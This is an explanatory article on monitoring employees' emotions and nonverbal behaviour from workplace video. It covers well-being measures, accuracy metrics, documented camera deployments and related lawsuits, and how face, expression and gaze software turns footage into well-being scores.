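# Monitoring employees' emotions and nonverbal behaviour from workplace video: accuracy, privacy and surveillance

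## What does a camera record about an employee, and what is well-being?

Emotion monitoring by workplace video is the use of cameras and software to estimate how employees feel. The software measures faces and head movements in footage of a meeting room, a desk or a video call, recording, for example, how often a person smiled or how long she looked at a colleague. A statistical model then converts these measurements into a score for mood, engagement or well-being. Researchers who develop these systems tend to justify them on the grounds that surveys take time and interrupt work. Critics object to the surveillance and doubt that the scores really measure mood, engagement or well-being.

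Suppose a woman in a planning team spends ninety minutes at a table with a small wide-angle camera in the middle. The software detects her face in many frames, labels most of them "neutral" and some "sad", and scores her positive emotion for the session at 4 out of 10. In a short questionnaire afterwards, she answers 8 when asked how often she feels joyful at work. We cannot tell from the recording which number is wrong. She may frown when she concentrates, she may have had a dull afternoon in a job she loves, or she may suspect that her manager will read her answer.

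Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Team Well-Being through Face Video Analysis with AI*, put a camera at the centre of each of 20 tables, where teams of four master's students worked on a project for an hour and a half a day over three days. Software followed each face and recorded emotion labels, head movement and who looked at whom. The students filled in a well-being questionnaire after each session. Fifty-six of them consented to take part, which gave the researchers 104 questionnaire records and about 93 hours of video. The questionnaire records were the ground truth, the measurement that researchers treat as correct when they train and test a model, so any disagreement between the software and a student counted as the software's error.

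### Five tasks for one camera

The same footage can be used to identify a person, detect an expression or infer a feeling, and people often confuse these uses. Identifying a person means matching measurements of their face against stored ones. Müller and colleagues needed only a weak form of this, since their software had to distinguish the people at a table using anonymous identifiers. Detecting an expression means reporting only what is visible, such as "lip corners raised", which anyone with the frame can check. Inferring a feeling means concluding from the raised lip corners that "she is happy". Nobody can check that from the frame alone, and psychologists disagree about how far, if at all, feelings can be inferred from faces.

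An estimate of well-being over weeks is even further removed from what the camera records. An employee can have a miserable day in a good month, so even a system that correctly read every feeling she had on camera would miss how she felt the rest of the time and how she judges the month as a whole.

Fatigue detection is a separate matter because it targets a physical state with fairly direct outward signs. *A Review of Methods for Unobtrusive Measurement of Work-Related Well-Being* (Anžur, Žinkovič and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies of drivers in which cameras captured eyelid closure, yawning and nodding. One study counted any eye closure of at least a second as a micro-sleep. These studies concern drowsiness, but much of the tiredness that employees complain of develops more slowly. *The validation of Chinese version of workplace PERMA-profiler* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024)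 distinguishes acute fatigue, which passes with rest or a change of task, from prolonged fatigue, which builds up when people have too little time to recover. The study measured prolonged fatigue with a questionnaire about the previous two weeks. Among its 312 workers in Taiwan, feeling fatigued had a correlation of −0.51 with positive emotion at work but only −0.25 with a sense of meaning (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation). Even a drowsiness alarm that works is therefore a poor measure of well-being.

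### What psychologists measure

Anžur and colleagues note that psychologists have no agreed definition of well-being. A workable definition is how well a person's life or work is going for them. This includes pleasant feeling (hedonic well-being) and a sense of purpose and of functioning well (eudaimonic well-being). Measures of well-being also cover different time scales. An emotion may last seconds and a mood a day or more, while job satisfaction is a fairly stable judgement of the job. Stress questionnaires measure the feeling that demands exceed one's ability to cope. Burnout is a longer-lasting state of exhaustion and cynicism about work.

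The most common framework in the part of the field that includes the camera studies is PERMA, which the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed in 2011. It divides well-being into positive emotion, engagement (absorption in what one is doing), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. In *The PERMA-Profiler*, Butler and Kern started with hundreds of candidate questions and cut them to fifteen, three for each part, through three studies with 7,188 people. Kern's workplace version adds questions on negative emotion, health, loneliness and overall happiness, for a total of 23.

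The examples below show how much the questions differ. The mood item follows one in Harvard Pop Center's *Measuring Well-Being at Work*. The meaning item is translated from the Italian scale in *Evaluating employees' positive functioning at work* (Concas, Shea and colleagues, 2026). The burnout item paraphrases a typical question. The rest come from questionnaires that Fortuna, Czerw and colleagues (2025) gave to Polish workers for *Flourishing at work*. The engagement and relationships items are from the general version of PERMA, which differs from the workplace version mainly in leaving out "at work".

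| Measure | Sample item | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How happy, annoyed or tired do you feel right now? | 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much) |
| Job satisfaction | "In many ways, my work is close to perfect" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
| Stress | In the past month, how often did something unexpected at work upset you? | 1 (never) to 5 (very often) |
| Burnout | How often does your work leave you emotionally drained? | Never to every day |
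| Positive emotion | "At work, how often do you feel joyful?" | 0 (never) to 10 (always) |
| Engagement | "How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing?" | 0 to 10 |
| Relationships | How far do you get help and support from others when you need it? | 0 to 10 |
| Meaning | "My work is meaningful" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
| Accomplishment | How often do you reach the important work goals you set yourself? | 0 to 10 |

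Müller and colleagues used PERMA+4, which adds physical health, mindset, the work environment and economic security to the five original parts of PERMA. They tried to predict only the original five. That was probably wise, since one economic-security item in the Italian version is about whether the respondent has enough savings for a financial emergency, which a camera on a meeting table could not detect.

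One common check on the reliability of these questionnaires is Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1 and is higher when answers to the questions in a scale correlate with each other. Fortuna and colleagues surveyed 1,070 people and found alphas of 0.93 for positive emotion, 0.90 for meaning and 0.86 for relationships. Engagement (0.74) and accomplishment (0.73) were below the study's threshold of 0.80. Another check is to have people answer the same questionnaire twice. When 66 workers did this two weeks apart, the correlation between their first and second answers ranged from 0.66 for relationships to 0.85 for meaning. If 0.66 is the reliability of the relationships score, then under standard test theory even a perfect measure of each worker's true level would have a correlation of only about 0.81 (the square root of 0.66) with a single survey score.

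Yang and colleagues report that a change of 0.57 points in one person's positive-emotion score, on a scale of 0 to 10, is enough to count as real. That figure seems to be a mistake, because their printed standard errors match the formula for the error of a group average rather than of one person's score. By their own definition, the standard error of measurement is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability), which is about 0.58 with their values of 1.6 and 0.87. The smallest detectable change is then 1.96 × √2 × 0.58, or about 1.6 points, so an employee whose score drops from 7 to 6 may not have changed.

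People's answers may also not clearly separate the five parts. In the Polish data, engagement and meaning correlated at 0.95 after allowing for measurement error, although a five-part model still fitted better than a single well-being factor. In the Taiwanese data, the five-part model fitted only roughly, and Yang and colleagues had to fix two of the correlations between parts at 1 to get a solution. Other well-being measures have weaknesses too. Jarden, Siegert and colleagues (2023), in *Wellbeing measures for workers*, appraised 18 new instruments developed between 2010 and 2020 and judged that none met the criteria for adequate design. They found no gold standard to test a new measure against.

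### Asking people, and why researchers still do it

A self-report is a person's own answer about how they feel. Researchers collect it either in a one-off survey or through short prompts during the day, a method called experience sampling. In *TrustmeWatcher*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used experience sampling with 17 office workers, who answered nine questions at intervals on a small desk device for between 10 and 28 workdays. They rated their mood from −3 to +3, and their tiredness and stress from 0 to 6, among other items. Prompts record feelings close to when they occur and show how one person varies from hour to hour. They also interrupt people, and Yu and colleagues warn that self-reports become burdensome when researchers request them too often. A one-off survey takes a few minutes and suits a lasting judgement such as job satisfaction, but it cannot show how a person's feelings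 change from day to day.

Both methods share some weaknesses. Questions about "the past month" rely on memory, and recent events may influence the answer. Some people click through without reading. Many prefer to look cheerful and competent, and at work they may also fear what the employer will do with the answers. Thought-Full's *PERMA Workplace Wellbeing Questionnaire*, written for staff of one service, states that responses will be anonymous and, in the same sentence, asks staff to indicate their area team. The organisers want results by team, but on a team of five this leaves little anonymity, and an employee who is unhappy with her manager has a reason to choose a 7 when her true answer is a 3.

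A peer reviewer of *Predicting Team Well-Being through Face Video Analysis with AI* called its survey data "too subjective" and asked whether the researchers could label the video objectively. It is hard to find an objective measure of the same thing. Human coders can label a face, but their labels record how the person looks to others. Cortisol, a hormone in saliva, tracks the body's stress response, and one study of ten construction workers used it as ground truth, but it does not measure whether they found their work worthwhile. Job satisfaction is the worker's own evaluation, so her answer is more authoritative than an outside measurement. *A Survey of Passive Sensing in the Workplace* (Nepal, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies with wearables and phones, excluding cameras, and found that most of those on well-being also relied on self-report.

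Developers present video as a way to avoid the burden and subjectivity of surveys, but they train their models to reproduce survey answers. If employees overstate their well-being in those surveys, a model that fits the data well will overstate it too.

### Expression, gaze and head pose

Researchers take three main kinds of feature from video of a face. The most familiar is facial expression. Software assigns each image a probability for each of a few labels, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Some programs also estimate valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the expression is. A more cautious description uses facial action units, which are individual muscle movements such as a raised inner brow or a pulled-up lip corner. Action units describe the face without naming a feeling, so researchers can separate what they observe from how they interpret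 it.

Gaze estimation means working out where, or at whom, a person is looking. *Automatically Detecting Confusion and Conflict During Collaborative Learning* (2024) used the OpenFace toolkit to extract eight gaze features for every face in every frame, along with head pose and action units. Müller and colleagues had no close view of the eyes, so they estimated gaze from the head's direction and the position of facial landmarks, assuming a 60-degree field of view. They could therefore easily have missed a sidelong glance made without moving the head.

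Head pose is the direction in which the head is turned, given as three angles: left or right, up or down, and tilt. Anžur and colleagues describe a study of student engagement in which the tilt of the face was the most informative cue, more so than any movement of the mouth or brows. Students with tilted heads tended to count as less engaged. In an office, a tilted head may instead mean that someone is holding a phone against their shoulder.

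### Reading an accuracy figure

Plain accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If 80 of 100 employees are content, a program that outputs "content" for everybody is right 80% of the time but identifies none of the 20 who are discontented. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers in each class. This program gets 100% for the content employees and 0% for the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A model that is right about 70% of the content employees and 50% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 60%.

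For scores on a scale, researchers often report the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual values. If two employees are predicted to score 60 and 40 but answer 70 and 45, the errors are 10 and 5, so the mean absolute error is 7.5. Nepal and colleagues cite a study of 39 workers at a Japanese company that used wrist sensors to forecast the next day's stress. On a scale of 0 to 100, the forecasts were off by 13.47 points on average.

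Whether that is good depends on how well one could predict without a sensor. Yu and colleagues made this comparison for a model that used computer activity, not video. They measured mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 1.3, predicting each person's own past average gave 0.85, and the model gave 0.78. Most of the model's improvement over the group average could therefore be achieved using only each person's past average.

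AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks people. An AUC of 0.8 means that, given a random stressed employee and a random unstressed one, the model scores the stressed one higher 80% of the time; 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A model with a high AUC can still perform poorly in practice. Anžur and colleagues describe a system that used students' locations on a WiFi network to separate the severely stressed from the rest with an AUC of 0.97. A later validation study produced many false positives, probably because so few participants were severely stressed. When a condition is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 10 of 1,000 employees are severely stressed, and a system flags 9 of them along with 5% of everybody else, it flags about 59 people, about 50 of them wrongly.

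## Where are employees filmed for signs of mood or attention?

Employers use software to analyse footage of staff in warehouses, at home and in vehicles. Most of the well-documented systems check who is present, whether a phone is in view or whether a driver is watching the road. There is much less evidence that employers score mood from video, and its quality varies. The best available evidence is an employer's own description of its system. A lawsuit gives detail, but from one side. An advertisement shows only that a product is for sale, and a patent filing only that a company thought the idea worth protecting.

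| Setting | What the software looks for | Who would use the output, and why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared offices (WeWork) | Smiles and other expressions | The company, to track moods | An executive's description of a prototype |
| Home workers (Sentinel AI) | Extra faces, phones, strangers at the computer | Managers and security staff, to protect clients' data | The employer's own staff FAQ; a lawsuit over one dismissal |
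| Call-centre staff (Orange Eye) | Phones, absence, other people in the room | Managers, to check that staff are working | Former employees' allegations |
| Trucks and vans (Lytx, Samsara, Geotab, Netradyne) | Identity, distraction, fatigue | Fleet managers, to coach drivers and prevent crashes | Settled lawsuits; vendors' announcements |
| Meetings (Microsoft) | Body language and expressions | Unknown | A patent filing |
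| Job applications (Imentiv AI) | Emotion in face and voice | Recruiters, to assess candidates | A vendor's offer |

### Offices and shops

The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that a few years ago an executive at WeWork, which rents out shared offices, suggested to a reporter that cameras in its buildings could track people's moods from their facial expressions. WeWork already had a prototype, but it gave even an uncomfortable smile a high score, and the plan did not succeed. Researchers did analyse employees' expressions in one Chinese office over thirty months, but a single office is weak evidence of what other employers do.

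Some official documents suggest wider use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), its analysis of a bill to restrict such tools, that some workplaces judge employees' attention from eye movements, body shifts and facial expressions captured by webcam. It did not name any of these workplaces or give a number. Its next example, call-centre software that grades calls and tells workers to sound happier, analyses voice.

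The committee also cited Affectiva, a company that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, as proof that emotion recognition is more than science fiction. Affectiva advertises a tool that combines facial expressions with eye tracking, heart rate, voice analysis and brain activity. This is good evidence that the product exists, but the committee did not identify an employer that uses it on staff.

Amazon's warehouse cameras are better documented, and they monitor work closely without estimating mood. The committee, citing press investigations and a report by the charity Oxfam, described cameras at each workstation that record where products are and log workers' mistakes. Amazon employs people to review the video and uses their responses to train the system. Other cameras can alert a manager when someone has been away from a workstation for too long.

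The clearest recent example from shops and restaurants monitors employees' words rather than their faces. Burger King announced in 2026 that it would put a chatbot named Patty into staff headsets to track whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to WFTV's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).

### Home workers and call-centre staff

Glennis Von Sander-Timinski had worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions since 2018 and had received good reviews. In August 2026, according to her lawsuit in New Jersey, the company told her that a program called Sentinel AI would photograph her through her webcam about every three minutes, roughly 160 times a day. She has lupus, which stress can aggravate, and she feared that the extra pressure would cause a flare-up. Her doctor wrote to the company that the monitoring was already worsening her anxiety and lupus, and asked for less frequent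 photographs.

She alleges that the company then gave her three options: accept the monitoring, make a six-hour round trip to an office each day, or lose her job. It dismissed her on 8 September. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) reported these details on 8 October, when her allegations were still untested in court. Her lawyers argue that the company refused a reasonable accommodation under New Jersey's anti-discrimination law. Their case, as reported, is about disability and the frequency of the photographs, and includes no claim that the software estimated her mood.

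The company's own documents support her description of the technology, but they don't establish why she lost her job. In a staff FAQ from the Covid period, Sutherland confirmed that Sentinel AI takes a still photograph every one to five minutes during scheduled shifts, except while the computer is locked. The software raises an alert if it detects a second face, a phone or an unauthorised user. It also sorts workers into a "Red Zone" and a "Green Zone" so that team leaders or a central monitoring team can step in. A manager or a security representative may view the photographs that triggered an alert. One employee question concerned a child coming in for a hug as a photograph is taken. Sutherland answered that the photograph would show up as two faces but that nobody would take action.

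Sutherland's stated reason for this monitoring is client confidence. Its staff handle confidential data, and a home has no access cards or supervisors to stop someone from photographing the screen. This is a real security problem, and a webcam check is at least relevant to it. But SoftwareOne's marketplace listing, *Sutherland Sentinel AI*, also advertises "productivity monitoring", and Sutherland's *Solution Overview Sentinel V2* advertises a searchable database of past images. Neither Sutherland's FAQ nor its sales pitch, *Secure Remote Workforces and Protect Data*, mentions mood, but an employer with such a database could later run expression software on the stored images of employees' faces.

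Errors are a more immediate concern. Sutherland concedes in its FAQ that AI results can never be 100% accurate and says that people check the alerts, though in the same FAQ it claims 100% accuracy at telling a real face from a picture of one. On its sales page, it claims to protect more than 11,000 employees. If Sentinel AI photographed each of them 160 times a day and wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of the pictures, reviewers would face about 17,600 false alerts a day. Even a low error rate could therefore overwhelm human review.

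Several former call-centre workers told Daily Dot that such errors cost them money. They said their employer's webcam software, once named "Orange Eye", often marked them as not working when they were. A former manager said that it photographed remote workers about every five to thirty minutes. Like Sentinel AI, it was meant to detect phones, empty chairs and unauthorised people. These are allegations, and nobody has published an error rate for the software.

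Chetu, a software company based in Florida, dismissed a remote worker who refused to keep his webcam on. A Dutch court ruled that the requirement violated his human rights, and he won about $73,000, as Hearing (2022) reported in *Staffer fired for refusing to keep his webcam on wins $73,000 payout*. Because the violation was the demand for a live camera, an employer could presumably lose a similar case without using any emotion software.

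### Drivers

Driver-facing cameras are the best-documented example, because truck drivers have sued over them. The largest of these lawsuits concerned Lytx, which sells dashcams that use AI to monitor driver behaviour. Employers have a strong reason to buy such cameras, because distracted driving kills thousands of people a year and exposes trucking companies to lawsuits.

Joshua Lewis, a truck driver, sued Lytx and his employer, Maverick Transportation, in 2021. He alleged that Lytx's in-cab cameras scanned drivers' faces in breach of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. Maverick settled with him in March 2023. Drivers for Gemini Motor Transport and Quikrete later joined the case against Lytx. FreightWaves reported in *Drivers settle class action with Lytx over in-cab surveillance, data gathering* that, according to the drivers' complaint, all three companies used Lytx's cameras.

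Lytx denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $4.25 million. A judge gave final approval on 25 July 2025, according to CDLLife's *Judge approves $4.25 million payout in Lytx trucker face scan lawsuit*. Eckert's *Final Approval Given to Truckers' $4.25M Lytx BIPA Settlement* (2025), which a law firm published, says the settlement covered about 85,000 drivers. Only about 3,600 of them, or 4%, were due to receive money. FreightWaves' *Each driver's payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case* reports payments of $650 to $850 each. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided exactly what the cameras measured.

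Other companies have settled similar claims. Samsara agreed to pay $3.95 million over a dashcam feature called Camera ID, according to *$3.95M Samsara Dash Cam Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit*. Loomis Armored agreed to pay $331,100. Its settlement covers people who drove vehicles with internal cameras in Illinois between May 2019 and March 2026 without first signing a consent form, according to ClaimDepot's *Loomis Armored $331K Driver BIPA Class Action Settlement*. These cases are good evidence that many employers film their drivers, but not that anyone scores drivers' moods, because the drivers objected to the collection of face data without proper consent.

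Vendors advertise products that detect fatigue and distraction. Automotive Fleet's *Geotab Adds AI-Powered Driver Coaching and Fatigue Detection Features* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Geotab announced fatigue monitoring, two-way audio, a way to measure whether coaching works, and privacy controls that depend on the vehicle's location. As in the drowsiness studies described earlier, a fatigue alarm can rely on visible signs such as closed eyes, without inferring feelings.

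Netradyne, a competitor, has started to automate its response to alerts, using AI agents that act on data from cameras in the cab (Lockridge, 2026, *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response*). The company presents this as a move from reporting events to shaping what happens next. If it works as advertised, a driver could get a response before any manager has looked at the video, which makes false alarms more important.

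In Netradyne's own published figures, distraction and following too closely made up more than 70% of severe alerts in the busiest ten minutes of the day, according to FleetOwner's *Netradyne identifies midday peak in severe driving alerts to improve fleet safety* (2026). This percentage does not measure how many of the alerts were correct.

Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, reported on 27 November that Amazon's delivery drivers were fighting a system that monitors their every movement. Rosenblum objects that the system keeps them working at breakneck speed. A camera that an employer justifies on safety grounds can also help to enforce a pace of work, and drivers may care far more about that than about whether software labels them as sad.

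### Meetings, job interviews and patents

Microsoft has filed a patent on recording body language and expressions in meetings, a setup similar to the table cameras that Müller and colleagues used with student teams. It is the only one of the four filings listed by The Irish Times that is about watching employees' faces. Amazon's covers emotions in the voice, and Nvidia's covers emotions in audio data.

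Meta's patent describes a wearable device that records the wearer's voice and surroundings. According to The Next Web (2026), it would listen at set times for tone, pace, pauses and breathing, and could relate mood to when the wearer takes medication. 404 Media reported in *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* that the stated aim is to sell people workouts that suit their mood, so this is a consumer product rather than a tool for employers.

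None of these filings shows that anyone uses the technology. The Irish Times points out that companies never commercialise most patents. Meta filed its application in December 2025, and after its publication in July 2026 the company said that a filing is not evidence of a coming product, as eWeek reported in *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions*. Meta has an interest in playing the filing down, but it is right. Patents do show a long-standing interest in emotion. Microsoft, for example, once filed a patent for targeting advertisements at people by mood, including how long the mood had lasted, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft files biometric emotion monitoring patent*.

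A product that reaches the market may not last. In 2020, Amazon launched the Halo Band, a fitness wearable that analysed tone of voice. After a public backlash, Amazon removed the microphones from the next model in 2021. It ended the line in 2023.

Patents can also give a poor picture of products in use. Sutherland's US patent for Sentinel AI concerns controlling the display of sensitive information when people work from home, according to Biometric Update's *Sentinel AI data privacy platform from Sutherland gets U.S. patent*. The staff FAQ gives far more detail about the photographs.

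Imentiv AI, a start-up in Cupertino, openly offers to read emotions in job interviews by analysing candidates' facial expressions and vocal tones, according to The Irish Times, which cites a report in The Atlantic. This is not evidence of how many recruiters use the service or what they do with the results.

### How common is it?

No reliable count of employers who score mood from video appears to exist. The figures people tend to quote cover monitoring more broadly, and don't separate out employers who use cameras or who use them to infer emotions. The consulting firm Gartner estimates that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some form, but The Irish Times notes that this can mean tracking locations, logging keystrokes, analysing messages or taking screenshots. In a 2023 American Psychological Association survey, cited by Tech Times UK, 51% of workers knew that their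 employer used technology to monitor them.

The firmest numbers are the 85,000 drivers in the Lytx settlement and the 11,000 employees whom the vendor Sutherland says it protects. Both figures are for camera systems built mainly for safety or security, so adding them would not give an estimate of emotion monitoring. The best available evidence of emotion monitoring is a handful of products, a failed prototype and the committee's unquantified statement about "some workplaces".

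It would be hard to count the workplaces that film employees for signs of mood or attention. Only a handful of US states require employers to disclose electronic monitoring, according to Tech Brew, so many workers could not answer a survey question about it correctly. A manager who bought a video or security package may not know every feature in it either. *California's New AI 'Bossware' Laws Are About to Take Effect*, from KQED, reports that it is unclear how many employers realise that software they already use may break those laws. If surveys find little use of this monitoring, that could be partly because respondents don't know about it.

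Market forecasts predict revenue and do not count the workplaces with cameras. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* repeats an estimate from The Atlantic that the global market for emotion AI will triple to $9 billion by 2030, which implies a starting value of about $3 billion. Firms that produce such forecasts usually sell them to vendors and investors, and vendors quote them to raise money and win customers, so everyone involved has a reason to prefer a large number. Workplace sales also depend on the law. After the European Union banned emotion AI in workplaces except for medical and safety purposes, the vendor MorphCast moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area.

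## How does software turn video into a well-being score?

The software in the student-team study is a chain of separate programs. One finds the faces in each frame, another identifies them, and others estimate expression and head direction. A statistical model then converts their output into a score for each part of PERMA. Müller and colleagues describe every step, so their system is a useful example. At 30 frames a second, a common rate, a session of an hour and a half contains 162,000 frames. That is too many to check by hand, so an early mistake can easily reach the final score.

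### Finding faces and telling people apart

The first program, RetinaFace, draws a box around each face. Cheong, Jolly and colleagues (2023) tested a version of it in *Py-Feat*, their free toolbox for analysing faces. They measured average precision, which reaches 1 when a program finds every face without false alarms. RetinaFace scored 0.76 on easy images but only 0.35 on hard ones, where faces were small, upside down or largely hidden. Their version did worse than RetinaFace's original developers had reported, so a better-tuned one would probably miss fewer faces. Detection also dropped when they masked part of the face, especially the nose. An employee who drinks from a mug or props her face on her hand may therefore be missing from the data for a while.

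The second program, ArcFace, turns each detected face into a list of numbers called a template. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. Müller and colleagues took a sample of frames from each video, sorted the templates into as many clusters as the team had members, and gave each cluster an anonymous identifier. The software then compares every new face with these stored templates using cosine distance, which treats two lists as arrows and measures how far their directions differ. A distance of 0 means the directions are the same.

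Choosing the nearest template for each face separately can give two people the same identity. Suppose the face on the left is 0.30 from Ana's template and 0.35 from Ben's, while the face on the right is 0.32 from Ana's and 0.60 from Ben's. Both faces are closest to Ana's template, so both would be labelled Ana. The Hungarian method avoids this by finding the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total distance. Labelling the left face Ana and the right face Ben gives a total of 0.90, and the reverse gives 0.67, so the software labels the left face Ben and the right face Ana.

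This works well as long as the right people are in view. If Ben leaves and a visitor leans over the table, the software may label the visitor as Ben unless it rejects matches above a maximum distance. The researchers put whiteboards and partitions between the tables, which kept other teams out of the background, but an open-plan office may have no such barriers.

They also used no conventional tracking, which would consider that a person sitting on the left a moment ago is probably still there. Labels can therefore switch between people from one frame to the next, and while Ana's and Ben's labels are swapped, her smiles count towards his well-being score.

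### Estimating the expression

For each face, a program called the Residual Masking Network produces seven probabilities that add up to 1, one for each of the usual emotion labels. *Facial Expression Recognition Using Residual Masking Network* (Pham, Vu and Tran, 2026) describes how it works, although other researchers were already using it by 2023. The network processes the image in four stages. At each stage, one part extracts visual features and another gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the result to the original, so a weight of 1 doubles the feature and a weight of 0 leaves it unchanged. This mostly strengthens features around the eyes, nose and mouth.

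Pham and colleagues trained and tested the network on FER2013, a set of 35,887 greyscale images from web searches, each 48 by 48 pixels. Some of the images contain no face. The network chose the dataset's label 74.14% of the time, compared with an estimated 65% for people. It had thousands of examples from which to learn how this dataset's labellers tended to answer, so its higher score doesn't mean it is better than people at reading faces. It did best on happiness (0.91) and much worse on sadness (0.59) and fear (0.56).

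When Cheong and colleagues tested the network on 500 images from a different collection, its average F1 score was 0.55. F1 combines the share of real cases that a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The network scored 0.77 for happiness but only 0.49 for neutral expressions. The neutral score probably matters more for office use, because people at a desk spend much of the day with no strong expression.

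Most of the deep-learning programs still worked fairly well when Cheong and colleagues made their test images much darker or brighter. But the researchers changed the brightness digitally, which does not reproduce a bright window behind someone's head or the grain of a cheap webcam in a dim room.

Covering part of the face impaired recognition more. Masking the eyes made it much harder to detect anger, fear, sadness and surprise, while masking the mouth affected the detection of disgust, happiness and neutral expressions. In a test of a separate program that detects muscle movements, the program became much worse at detecting the raised lip corners of a smile when the head was turned by 45 degrees. A camera in the middle of a table will often record people at such angles, because students turn side-on to it when they talk to their neighbours. Müller and colleagues chose not to rotate and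 straighten the faces before analysing them, since this can distort the image, but they acknowledge that the choice may have made emotions harder to recognise.

### From seven probabilities to one valence score

Many systems reduce the seven probabilities to a single valence score, from unpleasant to pleasant. Sun (2025), in *WELD*, the study of a Chinese office mentioned earlier, gives happy a weight of +1, sad −1 and angry −0.5. These are Sun's weights and not those of Müller and colleagues, who also use valence. Assume that the other four labels count for nothing, and take a face with these probabilities:

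- happy 0.10
- sad 0.10
- angry 0.20
- neutral 0.60

The valence is (1 × 0.10) − (1 × 0.10) − (0.5 × 0.20) = −0.10. This is negative even though the software assigns neutral by far the highest probability. The anger probability in this example is realistic, because Sun found an average of 0.194 over more than 700,000 measurements. Sun attributes much of that anger to the software misclassifying neutral faces.

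Setting the anger weight to zero would raise the score to exactly 0. When Sun tried this on the office data, none of eleven main results changed direction, and their sizes changed by less than 12%. The weight may therefore matter little when comparing weekdays with weekends, but it determines whether an individual employee whose manager sees "−0.10" appears unhappy.

Confusing two labels can matter even more. Two trained coders labelled 1,000 of Sun's frames by hand. Compared with their labels, the software confused neutral and sad in 23% of its errors. If the software moves all its probability from neutral to sad, valence falls from 0 to −1, half the scale.

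Software can partly correct its errors by comparing each person's score with her usual score. If an employee's face typically scores −0.10, a score of −0.10 today is not a sign of a bad mood. The comparison removes a constant error, such as one caused by naturally downturned lips, but not an error that varies with the angle of her head.

### Estimating who looks at whom

Müller and colleagues estimated gaze with SynergyNet, a program that reconstructs a face's three-dimensional shape and direction from a flat image. Their software then places all the heads in a virtual copy of the scene and extends a cone of vision from each. With the 60-degree field of view mentioned earlier, the cone extends 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead. Anyone whose face falls inside it can count as being looked at.

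Such a wide cone can include two people. Suppose two students sit 60 centimetres apart and a third faces one of them from 120 centimetres away. The other is about 27 degrees off to the side, still inside the cone. Unless the software counts only the person nearest the centre, it will record the third student as looking at both. Small errors in head direction matter this close to the edge. Cheong and colleagues tested a different head-pose program on videos of 20 people turning their heads and found an average error of about 4 degrees. The software also cannot use the cone to distinguish a student looking at a colleague from one reading a screen in front of him.

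The software stores the results in a gaze matrix, a table of how often each person looked at each of the others. In the made-up example below, which has three people, each row shows who was looking and each column shows whom they looked at.

| | at Ana | at Ben | at Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana looked** | – | 40 | 10 |
| **Ben looked** | 30 | – | 20 |
| **Chloe looked** | 50 | 30 | – |

The columns add up to 80 looks at Ana, 70 at Ben and 30 at Chloe. The rows add up to 50 looks by Ana, 50 by Ben and 80 by Chloe. Network researchers call the column totals in-degree centrality and the row totals out-degree centrality. Chloe has the highest out-degree and the lowest in-degree. She may feel ignored, or she may be a new colleague listening happily while the other two explain the project.

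The software also counts the occasions when two people looked at each other at the same time, because the matrix doesn't show whether Ben was looking back when Ana looked at him. Suppose there were 20 such occasions between Ana and Ben, 10 between Ana and Chloe, and 15 between Ben and Chloe. These 45 occasions account for 90 looks, half of the 180 in the table. All 10 of Ana's looks at Chloe were mutual, but only 10 of Chloe's 50 looks at Ana were. A third matrix records such imbalances. Its entry for this pair would be 40, because Chloe looked at Ana 40 more times than Ana looked at her.

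### From frames to 125 features

By this point, the software has several series of numbers for each person, including the seven emotion probabilities over time. It then calculates head speed from how far the centre of the face moves between two frames. If the software mixes up Ana and Ben, both their heads appear to jump across the table, which makes the head speeds wrong. The software also records how widely each head moved and the share of frames in which it identified the person.

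One series measures the brightness of the image rather than behaviour. The software calculates it from the red, green and blue values as √(0.299R² + 0.587G² + 0.114B²). The weights differ because people see pure green as more than twice as bright as pure blue. Brightness may affect how people feel, but it can also indicate the time of day or which team sat by the window. A model could therefore use it to tell teams apart without detecting any difference in their well-being.

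Next, the software fills gaps by linear interpolation, drawing a straight line between the last value before the gap and the first one after it. If Ana's happiness probability is 0.6 when she covers her mouth and 0.2 when she lowers her hand, the software fills in a steady decline that nobody observed. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of Facial Periodic Affect in Work-like Settings* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2022) instead used black images for frames with missing faces. This avoids inventing an expression, but a model may then learn from how often somebody turned away.

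Müller and colleagues also smoothed the emotion series with a 30-second rolling average, which replaces each value with the average of those around it. This removes flicker between labels, but it also nearly erases short expressions. For example, if a quick, genuine smile raises the happiness probability to 1 for one second and it is 0 for the other 29, the average is about 0.03.

Finally, the software summarises each series with eight statistics. Suppose someone's sadness probability over five minutes is 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30:

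| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.30 |
| 25th percentile | 0.10 |
| 75th percentile | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.09 |
| Slope | +0.06 per minute |

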